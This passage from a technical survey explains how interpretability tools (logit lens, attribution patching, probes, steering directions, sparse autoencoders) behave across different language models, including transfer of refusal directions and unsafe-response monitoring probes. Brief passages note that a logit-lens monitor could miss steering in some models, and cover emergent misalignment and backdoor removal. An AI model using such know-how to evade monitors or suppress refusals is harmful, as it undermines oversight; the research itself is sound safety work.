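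Hybrids depart furthest from the original design. They replace most of their attention layers with linear-attention or state-space layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it at each token. Qwen3.5, for example, combines full attention with Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention. The replacement layers still add to the residual stream, but they don't store how much position 50 drew from position 3, so methods that read attention patterns can't be used on them. TransformerLens 3.0 includes several hybrids, though Larson describes these implementations as rough and "proof-of-concept".

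### Reading predictions from the middle of a model

A procedure may run on every transformer but rely on something that only some of them do. The logit lens is an example. It takes the final normalization and the output matrix W, which a model normally applies after its last layer, and applies them earlier:

scores at layer l = Norm(xₗ)W

where xₗ is the residual stream after layer l. If "Paris" gets the highest score at layer 20 on the prompt "The capital of France is", the model seems to have found the answer by then. The method requires no fitting, and it will run on any model with a residual stream and an output matrix.

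The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents a likely next token in the same way as the last layer, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the method is well known to fail at early layers. The tuned lens is meant to fix this by fitting a map for each layer that converts that layer's activations into a form the output matrix can decode. It can recover predictions that the logit lens misses, but unlike the logit lens, it requires researchers to train new maps for each model.

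Nadaf used the logit lens to study function vectors, which are steering directions that make a model perform a task. To build one for antonyms, Nadaf subtracted the mean activation on 15 inputs without worked examples from the mean on 15 inputs with them. Adding the resulting vector to a prompt without examples should make the model produce an antonym. The study covered 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

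The procedure's success depended on the model and the task. For turning verbs into the past tense, it reached 82–98% accuracy on all six models. For finding a broader term, such as "animal" for "dog", it reached 90% on the base version of Gemma and 9% on the base version of Llama. For capitalizing a word, it reached 41–87% on the Llama and Gemma models but only 3–9% on the Mistral models. These are the best results across all layers and at least eight steering strengths, so they may overstate how well the vectors would work with settings chosen in advance. Within each model, steering tended to work better on tasks that the model did better without it.

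In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering passed a threshold of 10% accuracy while the logit lens stayed below it at every layer. Nadaf had expected steering to fail wherever the lens could not find the correct answer. In a separate check of 14 such gaps, a tuned lens closed only 1. That lens could rescale and shift each entry of an activation but could not mix entries, so it would not have corrected for a rotation between layers. A more flexible probe found the answer in 5 of the original 10 combinations, so in at least those cases the information was present in a form that the logit lens could not read.

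The three model families also differed after steering. In Mistral, function vectors raised the logit lens's accuracy in decoding the correct answer from intermediate layers by as much as 91 percentage points. In Llama and Gemma, the vectors steered the model equally well but barely changed what could be decoded on tasks where the lens had failed. A monitor that relies on the logit lens to detect steering might therefore work on Mistral but miss the same intervention on Llama.

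Differences in architecture don't seem to explain this. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and residual stream vectors of 4,096 numbers, and TransformerLens groups them under the same pattern. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and shorter vectors, yet Llama behaved like Gemma. The study tested too few models to identify the cause, but differences in training are an obvious candidate.

### Patching and its gradient approximation

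For activation patching, a researcher needs a clean prompt, a corrupt prompt to supply the replacement activations, and a measure m of the behaviour. A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The corrupt prompt changes the names so that a different answer is correct, and m is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one.

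The prompts themselves may not transfer between models, because the clean and corrupt versions have to line up token by token and models divide text into tokens differently. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a library built on an older version of TransformerLens. They had to drop 69 of the 334 prompt pairs they prepared to study refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct because the two versions did not line up.

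Patching every component separately is slow, because each test takes another run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using activations from the two prompts and a gradient:

estimated change in m = (a_corrupt − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a describes how m responds to a tiny change in the activation a. Attribution patching's estimate is accurate if m keeps responding at the same rate from the clean value of a to the corrupt one. Suppose m equals a up to a maximum of 1, and a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one. Real patching lowers m from 1 to 0. But at a = 3 a tiny change in a has no effect on m, so the gradient is zero and so is the estimate.

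A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient along the path between the two values. In this example, the gradient is 0 for two thirds of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the difference of −3 gives the correct answer, −1. How often flat regions like this occur depends on the model's weights, so the same approximation can be accurate in one model and inaccurate in another with the same architecture.

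Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on six models and changed only the model's name in the code. They tested two tasks, IOI and "greater-than", in which the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. For each model they kept roughly the top 70% of attention heads and MLPs as the circuit. They then tested whether the circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour, using the score

F = (m_circuit − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt)

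A score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the whole model on the corrupt prompt. In the patching test, components outside the circuit received activations from the corrupt prompt, while in the ablation test their outputs were set to zero.

| Model | IOI, patching | IOI, ablation | Greater-than, patching | Greater-than, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
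| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

The procedure works about equally well on all six models, judging by the patching scores, but the ablation scores suggest that it succeeded on IOI in Phi-2 and mostly failed in Gemma. Gemma isn't uniformly difficult, since its circuit for greater-than scored 0.858. The high patching scores are less impressive when a circuit includes 70% of the components, because it leaves out relatively little. On IOI in Gemma, the circuit did only 1.2 times as well as a random selection of the same size. Setting outputs to zero is also imperfect, because it can put a model into a state that no real input would produce.

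The best method may also depend on the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching scored better than EAP-IG on ablation, 0.883 against 0.698. In Llama-3.2-1B, it scored worse, 0.215 against 0.346. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

Even on one model, a method can score high without finding the circuit that researchers expected. Earlier research had identified 15 attention heads that carry out IOI in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG ranked nine of them among its top 15 components. Another method, contextual decomposition, included none of them and mostly selected MLPs, but scored 0.894 on patching and 1.000 on ablation.

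The two tests can also give conflicting results on safety-relevant behaviour. In the refusal experiment's patching test, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. In the ablation test, however, the isolated circuit leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model did with harmless ones. Seth and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a circuit with several measures and directly testing any intervention it is meant to guide.

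CircuitKIT can search for circuits in any model that its version of TransformerLens loads, because the search only reads and changes activations. Pruning a model or retraining only part of it takes more work for each model family, because the software needs the name and layout of each weight matrix. CircuitKIT's entries for this information are fully tested for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and less thoroughly tested for Mistral, Phi, GPT-2 and Falcon.

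### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features inside a model contributed to one prediction. For example, given the prompt "The capital of France is", it might connect features for "France" and "capital" to the output "Paris".

Because individual MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers first train a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Researchers then replace the MLPs with the transcoders and run the prompt, keeping the attention weights and normalization scaling fixed at their values in the original model. This makes the path from one feature to the next linear, so the direct effect of an active feature on a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The graph also includes error terms for whatever the transcoders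 fail to reproduce. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show that a head moved information from one word to another, but not why the head attended there.

The code that builds the graph can work with many models, but each model needs its own transcoders, trained on its activations. Larger dictionaries can give more detailed graphs but take more computing power. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much time fitting adds to an analysis. Its library has tests for more than 15 architectures and includes both attribution methods and SAEs. Scoring the input tokens for one prediction typically takes seconds, while an analysis with a large SAE can take hours.

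## Can a probe or steering direction fitted in one model be used in another?

A probe or steering direction fitted in one model usually fails when copied unchanged into another. The two residual streams may differ in width, and even if the widths match, the same content may lie along different directions in each model.

A probe copied from one model can fail in another that holds the same information along a different axis. Suppose a probe in model A is (1, 0), and a positive score means "true". The activation (2, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the probe classifies it as true. In model B, the same content is rotated by 90 degrees, so the activation is (−1, 2). The copied probe gives a score of −1, which means "false". Rotating the probe by 90 degrees as well makes it (0, 1), and the score is 2 again.

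Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, copied probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The copied probes performed at chance, even though the models have the same number of layers and the same width. Probes that used coordinates common to both models transferred well, so the models share some structure that the copied probes did not capture.

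### Two ways to carry a tool across

One remedy is to fit a map between the models. Armstrong and colleagues do this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and record the activation at the last token, at the same relative depth in each.
2. Subtract each model's average activation, which leaves a table X for the source model and a table Y for the target, with one row per prompt.
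3. Find the matrix W that minimizes ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖². The first term penalizes bad predictions of the target's activations. The second keeps W small, which matters because there may be fewer prompts than dimensions. To choose λ, they test how well the map predicts each prompt when the fit leaves that prompt out.
4. Multiply the source's direction v by W to get the carried direction vW, and rescale it.

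In the two-dimensional example, fitting the map would recover the 90-degree turn, which sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). This method requires labeled examples only in the source model, to make the tool, but the researcher needs access to the activations of both models.

The other remedy requires no fitting in the target model. Bakker and Louizos choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe every activation by its angle to the activation of each anchor. Suppose two anchors have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A. The activation (2, 1) is 27 degrees from the first anchor and 63 degrees from the second. In model B, the anchors have the activations (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the corresponding activation, (−1, 2), is again 27 and 63 degrees from them. A probe trained on the pair of angles in A therefore works unchanged in B.

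Angles stay the same if one model's space is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's, but they change if one axis is stretched more than another. A fitted map can correct for uneven stretching. Anchors are also less useful for steering, because a researcher can't add a list of angles to the residual stream. But one set of anchors works for any number of models, without a separate map for each pair. Bakker and Louizos also join the activations of all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models.

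### How much of a tool's effect survives the map

Armstrong and colleagues transferred three tools between all 110 ordered pairs of their eleven models, which come from five families and have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The tools were the refusal direction, the sentiment probe, and the correctness direction, which is used to choose among candidate answers.

To test the refusal direction, they added it to the target's activations and counted how many of 64 harmless requests the target then refused. They left out Mistral-7B as a target because its own refusal direction barely works, which left 100 model pairs for this test.

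Results depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. The first three columns of numbers below give recovery, averaged over pairs. The last gives the carried sentiment probe's accuracy minus the native probe's, in percentage points.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | −7.8 |
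| The same, plus unlabelled task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | +0.2 |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | −0.9 |
| GSM8K only (school maths problems) | 2% | −66% | 15% | −32.0 |

A negative recovery means the model did worse at choosing answers with the carried direction than without it. "Task prompts" are texts of the kind the tool works on: harmful and harmless instructions for refusal, questions with candidate answers for correctness, and reviews for sentiment. The fit did not use the labels on these texts.

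For refusal, adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 102% of the native effect. Armstrong and colleagues repeated this with five random draws of prompts for each pair of models, and 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80% of the native effect. The weakest run recovered 44%, so an unlucky draw can still produce a poor tool.

A big enough push in any direction might change a model's behaviour, so as a control, Armstrong and colleagues tested random directions of the same size. These recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, whether the researchers drew them in the target model or carried them over from the source.

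The 102% recovery comes from a single strength for each target, the smallest at which the native direction made the model refuse half of the harmless requests, so it doesn't mean that the carried direction is better than the native one. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95% with task prompts and 67% with ordinary questions alone. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) gives a reason to prefer the full range. Pinto compared the effect of a steering direction in ordinary chat with its effect when the same model works as an agent that uses tools. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the effect was larger in the agent at one strength and smaller at another. Pinto studied transfer between settings rather than between models, but a comparison between models at one strength has the same weakness.

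When the map included task prompts, model size and family made almost no difference to how well the refusal direction transferred. On average, transferred directions recovered 102% of the native effect, both within and across families. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B had 101% of the native effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer gave 96%. Source size did matter for the correctness direction on ARC-Challenge. Directions from the two smallest models recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target, while those from every model with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86%. The low recoveries may have more to do with the direction than with the map, because the correctness direction hardly helps on ARC-Challenge even in the two small models it came from.

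### What the coverage score measures

Recovery on ARC-Challenge was only 16%, even though the ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC-Challenge, because those questions came without candidate answers. The correctness direction works on a question followed by a candidate answer.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute such results to coverage, the extent to which the activations used to fit the map vary along the tool's direction. In the two-dimensional models, suppose we fit the map on four prompts with activations (3, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−3, 0) in model A, and set λ to 1. Along the first axis, the squares of these activations sum to 20, so ridge regression keeps a share of 20/(20 + 1), or about 0.95. The activations don't vary along the second axis, so the share there is 0.

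- The tool (1, 0) becomes (0, 0.95) in model B. Its direction is exactly right, and rescaling restores its length.
- The tool (0, 1) becomes (0, 0). The map has lost it entirely.
- The tool (1, 1) becomes (0, 0.95), although the correct version is (−1, 1). Half of the tool has gone missing, and the carried direction is 45 degrees off.

The coverage score is the length of what ridge regression keeps of the tool, divided by the tool's original length:

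c = ‖vS‖ / ‖v‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

It is about 0.95 for the first tool, 0 for the second and 0.67 for the third. Computing it takes no labels from the target model.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a proposition about the score. It assumes that the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, plus random noise, both on the prompts used to fit the map and on the prompts that define the tool. Under this assumption, the carried tool differs from the native one, on average over the noise, only because of the part of the tool that the map's prompts leave uncovered. The angle θ between the two satisfies

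sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

If coverage is complete, the angle is zero. The factor κ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. It equals 1 if one model is a rotated copy of the other, and it grows if the target represents the tool's direction much more weakly than other directions. For the tool (1, 1) above, κ is 1 and the bound is 48 degrees, close to the true angle of 45 degrees.

The bound is weaker for real models, whose κ is larger. The map fitted on ordinary questions covers the refusal direction with an average score of 0.88. At that score, the transferred direction would be at most 28 degrees off if κ were 1, but the bound allows any angle if κ is above about 2.1.

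Measured recovery follows the coverage score fairly well. Refusal runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. Over all pairs, maps and draws, the rank correlation between coverage and performance was between 0.67 and 0.71 for refusal and correctness, and 0.45 for sentiment. Most of this correlation comes from comparing maps fitted on different prompts. When Armstrong and colleagues held the prompts fixed at ordinary questions and compared pairs of models, the correlation for refusal was −0.05. The coverage score can therefore indicate that a map needs more prompts, but it can't help choose which of several source models to carry a tool from.

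To choose the source, they propose a different test, which also needs no labels. They replace the target's activation on ordinary prompts with the one the map predicts, then measure how much the target's next-token probabilities change. Choosing the source that caused the smallest change raised average refusal recovery with ordinary questions from 54% to 67%. The best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

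The assumption of a linear relation has some support, since the models arrange the same prompts in similar ways. Halfway through the layers, their average CKA (a similarity score from 0 to 1) was 0.84, and it fell to 0.01 when Armstrong and colleagues shuffled the prompts so that they no longer matched across models. A nonlinear map predicted the target's activations only slightly better than a linear one. But even on familiar kinds of prompts, the linear map explained only about half of the variation at that depth. The tools seem to transfer anyway because the map captures the few directions they need.

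### What a carried tool saves

Transferring a refusal direction saves very little, because a researcher who has 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to improve the map could also use them to build the direction in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction built this way recovered 97% of the full native effect, compared with 103% for the transferred direction. They conclude that the successful transfer is evidence of corresponding mechanisms in the two models but saves no labelling.

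Transferring a probe or direction is more useful when labels are hard to get. Someone has to label which answers are right to build a correctness direction, but fitting the map takes only unlabelled answers. On ARC-Challenge, a direction transferred using 200 unlabelled questions worked about as well as one built in the target model from 25 labelled questions. When all 200 were labelled, the target's own direction did better than the transferred one, at 109% against 88%. A sentiment probe transferred using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews, but this advantage disappeared with about 50 labelled reviews.

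These savings also require the researcher to know in advance what kind of text the tool works on. That is easy when the text is reviews, but harder when the tool is meant to catch a behaviour nobody has seen in the new model. All three tools are also single directions. Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAE features or circuits, which they think may need a different form of map.

### Probes that use angles to anchors

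Bakker and Louizos tested anchors on three groups of tasks closer to monitoring a deployed model. In the first, the probe predicts which option in a multiple-choice question is correct, using activations from just before the model answers. In the second, it predicts whether the model's response is unsafe, as judged by a separate safety classifier. In the third, it predicts from the first 128 tokens of a solution to a maths problem whether the final answer will be right.

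They report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Chance is 50%. For the transferred probes below, they chose the source model whose probe worked best on the other source models, without using labels from the target model.

| Task | Native probe, ordinary | Native probe, anchors | Carried probe, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, two options | 94.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
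| SciQ, two options | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 89.4 | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Correct solutions, MATH-500 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

A native probe performs only slightly worse when a few hundred angles replace its thousands of activation entries, and on maths it performs better. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, transfer loses almost nothing, with an average AUROC of 95.9 over all source models, without selection. On TruthfulQA, the same average was 72.5, against 89.1 for the native probe. AUROC also somewhat understates the loss from transfer, since transferred probes lose more at the low false-alarm rates that a deployed monitor would need.

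Most of the performance lost in transfer on TruthfulQA came from one target model, Llama-3.2-3B, where the probes from every other model scored near chance. Its own probe worked well, so the information was present in the model. Bakker and Louizos observe that transfer tended to be worse into models that answered fewer questions correctly, and Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate on TruthfulQA. They found a similar pattern with model size on MMLU. A probe from a 1B Llama model scored 94.8 on the 70B model, where a native probe scored 96.0, but a probe from the 70B model scored near chance on the 1B model. The 1B model's native probe scored only 68.2, so the small model contained much less information for a probe to find.

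The target model's weakness probably doesn't fully explain why the anchored probe failed in Llama-3.2-3B. Armstrong and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, and their carried correctness directions recovered an average of 98% of the native gain across all eleven targets, the smallest of which was Llama-3.2-1B. The results aren't directly comparable, because their tool works on completed answers and the anchored probe works before the model has answered. Still, a fitted map might have succeeded in Llama-3.2-3B where the anchors did not.

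Probes from other models also failed to detect information that was present in GPT-OSS-20B. They scored 52.4, barely above chance, at predicting whether its maths solutions were correct, while probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 78.5. It was the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, which Bakker and Louizos suggest might have contributed to the failure. But its architecture does not block transfer in general, since probes from other models scored 94.4 on it when predicting the correct option in multiple-choice questions.

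Probes can still work when most anchors are matched incorrectly. In one test, Bakker and Louizos hid the correspondence between two models' anchors and tried to recover it from the distances between anchors alone. They matched only 20.7% correctly, but probes using the resulting coordinates kept more than 90% of their AUROC. The probes apparently rely on the broad arrangement of the anchors, and a wrongly matched anchor may still be a similar text.

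### Probes and steering directions need different maps

A probe and a steering direction that are the same list of numbers in one model may need to become different lists in another. Suppose model B stores everything as model A does, except that it doubles the first coordinate, so (x, y) becomes (2x, y). Adding the steering direction (1, 1) in A raises both coordinates by 1. The same change in B raises the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 1, so the steering direction in B is (2, 1). The probe (1, 1) in A computes x + y. Getting the same score in B requires halving the first coordinate, so the probe in B is (½, 1).

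Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore fit two maps for each pair of models. A steering direction goes through the map from A to B. A probe goes through the transpose of the map from B to A, since scoring an activation of B amounts to translating it back into A and applying the original probe. (Armstrong and colleagues send all their tools forwards, which is consistent with this. Their tools are differences of means, and the difference of means in B is the one from A after the forward map.)

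Sadeghi and Becker also compared probing and steering within each model. They built a series of directions ranging from the difference of means to one that corrects for the spread of examples within each class. The corrected directions made the best probes, with an AUROC of 96–98%, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. Directions nearer the difference of means worked best for steering. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the model's behaviour only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference of means, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. A good probe may therefore be weak for steering even in the model it was fitted in.

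One experiment transferred probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using maps fitted on neutral Wikipedia text. Across the twelve combinations of source model, target model and concept, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the margin above chance in AUROC achieved by probes fitted in the target model. Transferred steering directions had 44–93% of the effect of directions fitted in the target model, and kept a smaller share than the probes did in 11 of the 12 combinations.

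The evidence for a real difference is moderate. Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance for calling a tool shared between models, and nine of the twelve combinations were inconclusive by those thresholds. The native probes also scored close to perfect, which compresses differences near the top. On a scale that corrects for this, the carried probes kept 65–79% and did better than steering in nine of twelve combinations.

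### Why random directions matter

Steering results are hard to interpret without random directions for comparison. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) found that directions carried from one model to another had large effects but failed this comparison.

Syed studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow task starts to misbehave on unrelated ones. Syed gave four models from different families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the same extra training on insecure code. Afterwards, they often put code into responses that didn't need it. Syed counted such responses on 115 prompts and defined a misalignment direction as the difference between the average activations of the retrained and original models.

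Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of responses with stray code by between 21 and 51. Random directions of the same size had much less effect in three of the four models, and the result for Gemma was borderline. Syed then used ridge regression to map the directions from one model to another. In 6 of the 12 pairs, the mapped direction reduced the count by between 13 and 46. The direction from Qwen lowered Llama's count from 79 to 33, nearly as much as Llama's own direction did. But in all six pairs, a random direction of the same size had at least half as much effect as the mapped one, which was Syed's criterion for failure.

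One possible reason is that the transferred directions were larger, and a large change in almost any direction could disrupt the model's tendency to write code. In Llama, random directions had little effect when they matched the size of Llama's own direction, but a large effect when they matched the size of a transferred one.

The two studies also measured different things. Armstrong and colleagues counted the appearance of a new behaviour, refusing harmless requests, which adding an arbitrary direction rarely causes, while Syed counted the disappearance of an existing behaviour, which general disruption can also cause. Syed also tried to induce the behaviour by adding each model's own direction to the original, well-behaved version. Responses with stray code rose from 4 to 14 in Qwen and did not rise in the other three models. Even a model's own direction was much better at suppressing the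 behaviour than at producing it.

The transferred directions worked better as probes than for steering. They separated the retrained model from the original with an accuracy of 72–93% in 11 of the 12 pairs, although the uncertainty was very large for all three transfers into Gemma. Syed concludes that transferred directions could help to screen models for misalignment but not to correct it.

*VERS* (2026) maps a steering direction that shortens the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model into models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. The mapped direction reduced the number of tokens in the larger models' outputs by 30–35%, while random directions put through the same maps made the outputs 4–7% longer. A difference-of-means direction built in each larger model shortened answers less than the mapped direction did, so high recovery can partly reflect a weak native direction. The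 larger models answered at least 97.8% of the test questions correctly before steering, so the test was too easy to show whether the shorter answers came with worse reasoning.

### Which disagreements coverage explains

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reported that maps fitted on one domain of reasoning break down on others. The range of prompts used to fit the maps explains this earlier failure well. In the newer study, a map fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. (An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average.) A single map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47. But a map fitted on eight of them still scored −0.62 on the ninth, so using varied prompts doesn't make up for leaving out the domain being tested.

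It also fits an earlier success. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for two safety tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). They trained their maps on data from each task, so the maps probably covered the directions they needed to transfer.

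*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a fitted map to transfer vectors that steer a model's language between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The same kind of map can also transfer the weights of an SAE. Transfer worked better for languages that appear more often in a large sample of web text. In Gemma-2-2B, the model's own vector for Bulgarian succeeded 31% of the time, while the one transferred from Gemma-2-9B succeeded 1% of the time. If the text used to fit the map contained little Bulgarian, that would explain the poor transfer, even though the two models belong to the same family.

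Limited coverage in the text used to fit the maps may also partly explain the weaker steering that Sadeghi and Becker found. Their maps explained 48–70% of the variation on neutral text but only 13–47% on texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Armstrong and colleagues got a similarly partial result for refusal with ordinary questions, and using task prompts closed the gap. Nobody has yet tried task prompts with Sadeghi and Becker's directions. Coverage alone wouldn't explain why their probes transferred better than their steering directions, since both depended on maps fitted on the same neutral text.

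For anchors, the nearest equivalent of coverage is the distance from a new example to the closest anchor. Bakker and Louizos found that probes for unsafe responses carried to another model scored 65.1 when they also moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, and 79.6 when they moved from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails. The Toxic-chat examples also lay further from the anchors. But distance doesn't explain the results for Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA or GPT-OSS on maths, because in both cases the anchors came from the same kind of questions as the test. There the models seem to arrange the relevant examples differently, at least as measured by angles.

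It is still unclear how well steering transfers to small models. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) found in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* that steering transfers for most concepts above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. But Armstrong and colleagues' own two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect. The choice of prompts for the map or the choice of concepts could explain the difference. As Pinto points out, Agarwal judged success at one chosen steering strength, so part of the apparent effect of size could come from how well that strength suited each model.

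Syed fitted the maps on activations from only 115 prompts, which can cover at most a few hundred of the more than a thousand dimensions in each model. Poor coverage could make a transferred direction little better than an arbitrary one, but it can't explain why arbitrary directions suppressed the behaviour so effectively. Computing the maps' coverage scores, then repeating the test with every direction scaled to the size of the native one, would show how much of the failure is due to the maps and how much to the size of the steering vectors.

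## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features in different models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained separately on different models find some of the same features. How many they share is hard to determine because even two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model can have largely different dictionaries. The question matters partly because replacing an SAE takes far more data and computing power than replacing a probe or a steering direction.

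### One dictionary for one layer

An SAE's encoder W₁ scores every dictionary entry, a function σ sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder W₂ adds up the remaining entries. In one line, the reconstruction of an activation z is

ẑ = σ((z − b₁)W₁ + b₂)W₂ + b₁

In the basic version, σ is ReLU, and the training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the scores. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared this version with several newer ones. TopK SAEs keep the k highest scores and need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs keep only scores above a threshold, which is learned separately for each entry.

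In a simple example, a layer's activations have two numbers, and a TopK SAE with k = 1 has three entries: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both b vectors are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. The activation (3, 4) gives scores of 3, 4 and 5. The SAE keeps only the 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the reconstruction is exact. If activations like this one occur mostly on text about Paris, researchers will label the third entry "Paris".

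Suppose a model B stores the same content rotated by 90 degrees, so the same text produces the activation (−4, 3). The same SAE, copied into model B, gives scores of −4, 3 and 0. The second entry is active instead of the "Paris" entry. The reconstruction is (0, 3), which misses 16/25, or 64%, of the activation's squared length.

The dictionary also depends on the training sample. Training reduces the loss on that sample, so a direction that rarely occurs in it may get no entry. Different layers of the same model have different activations, because the attention and MLP blocks between them add to the residual stream, so researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. The order of the entries is arbitrary, so entry 500 in one SAE has no particular connection to entry 500 in another.

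### What researchers release for each model

Training SAEs for a whole model is a large job. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so an SAE with 131,072 entries needs about 1.1 billion weights for its encoder and decoder. SAEs of this size for all 32 layers would together have more than four times as many weights as the model itself. Storing the training activations from a single layer for 8 billion tokens, at two bytes per number, would take about 66 terabytes.

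Most researchers therefore use suites of SAEs that someone else has trained. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, with hundreds of SAEs for the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a new suite for the next generation of models, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce this suite. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 entries, with 30–60 active at a time, for finding the features behind a behaviour.

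Other SAE suites cover other model families. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Llama Scope offers dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 entries for Llama-3.1-8B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides two SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, two of them mixture-of-experts models, for a total of 544 SAEs.

These SAEs are incomplete even for the models they were made for. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested Llama Scope at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller dictionaries left 37–42% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the larger ones left 32–36%. A feature can therefore be present in a model but missing from its SAE, which complicates comparing two models' dictionaries.

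### From a base model to its chat version

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further. The chat model starts from the base model's weights, so an SAE is more likely to work on both than on two unrelated models. In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues reported in a forum post that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues matched features between SAEs trained separately on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-1-2B. They kept the roughly half of the feature pairs that passed their filters and compared how the two sets of features were arranged. On SVCCA, a similarity score from 0 to 1, the matched features scored 0.84 and randomly paired features scored 0.008. This suggests that the two models have many features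 in common, but because each SAE was used on the model it was trained on, the experiment doesn't measure how well the base model's SAE would work on the instruction-tuned model.

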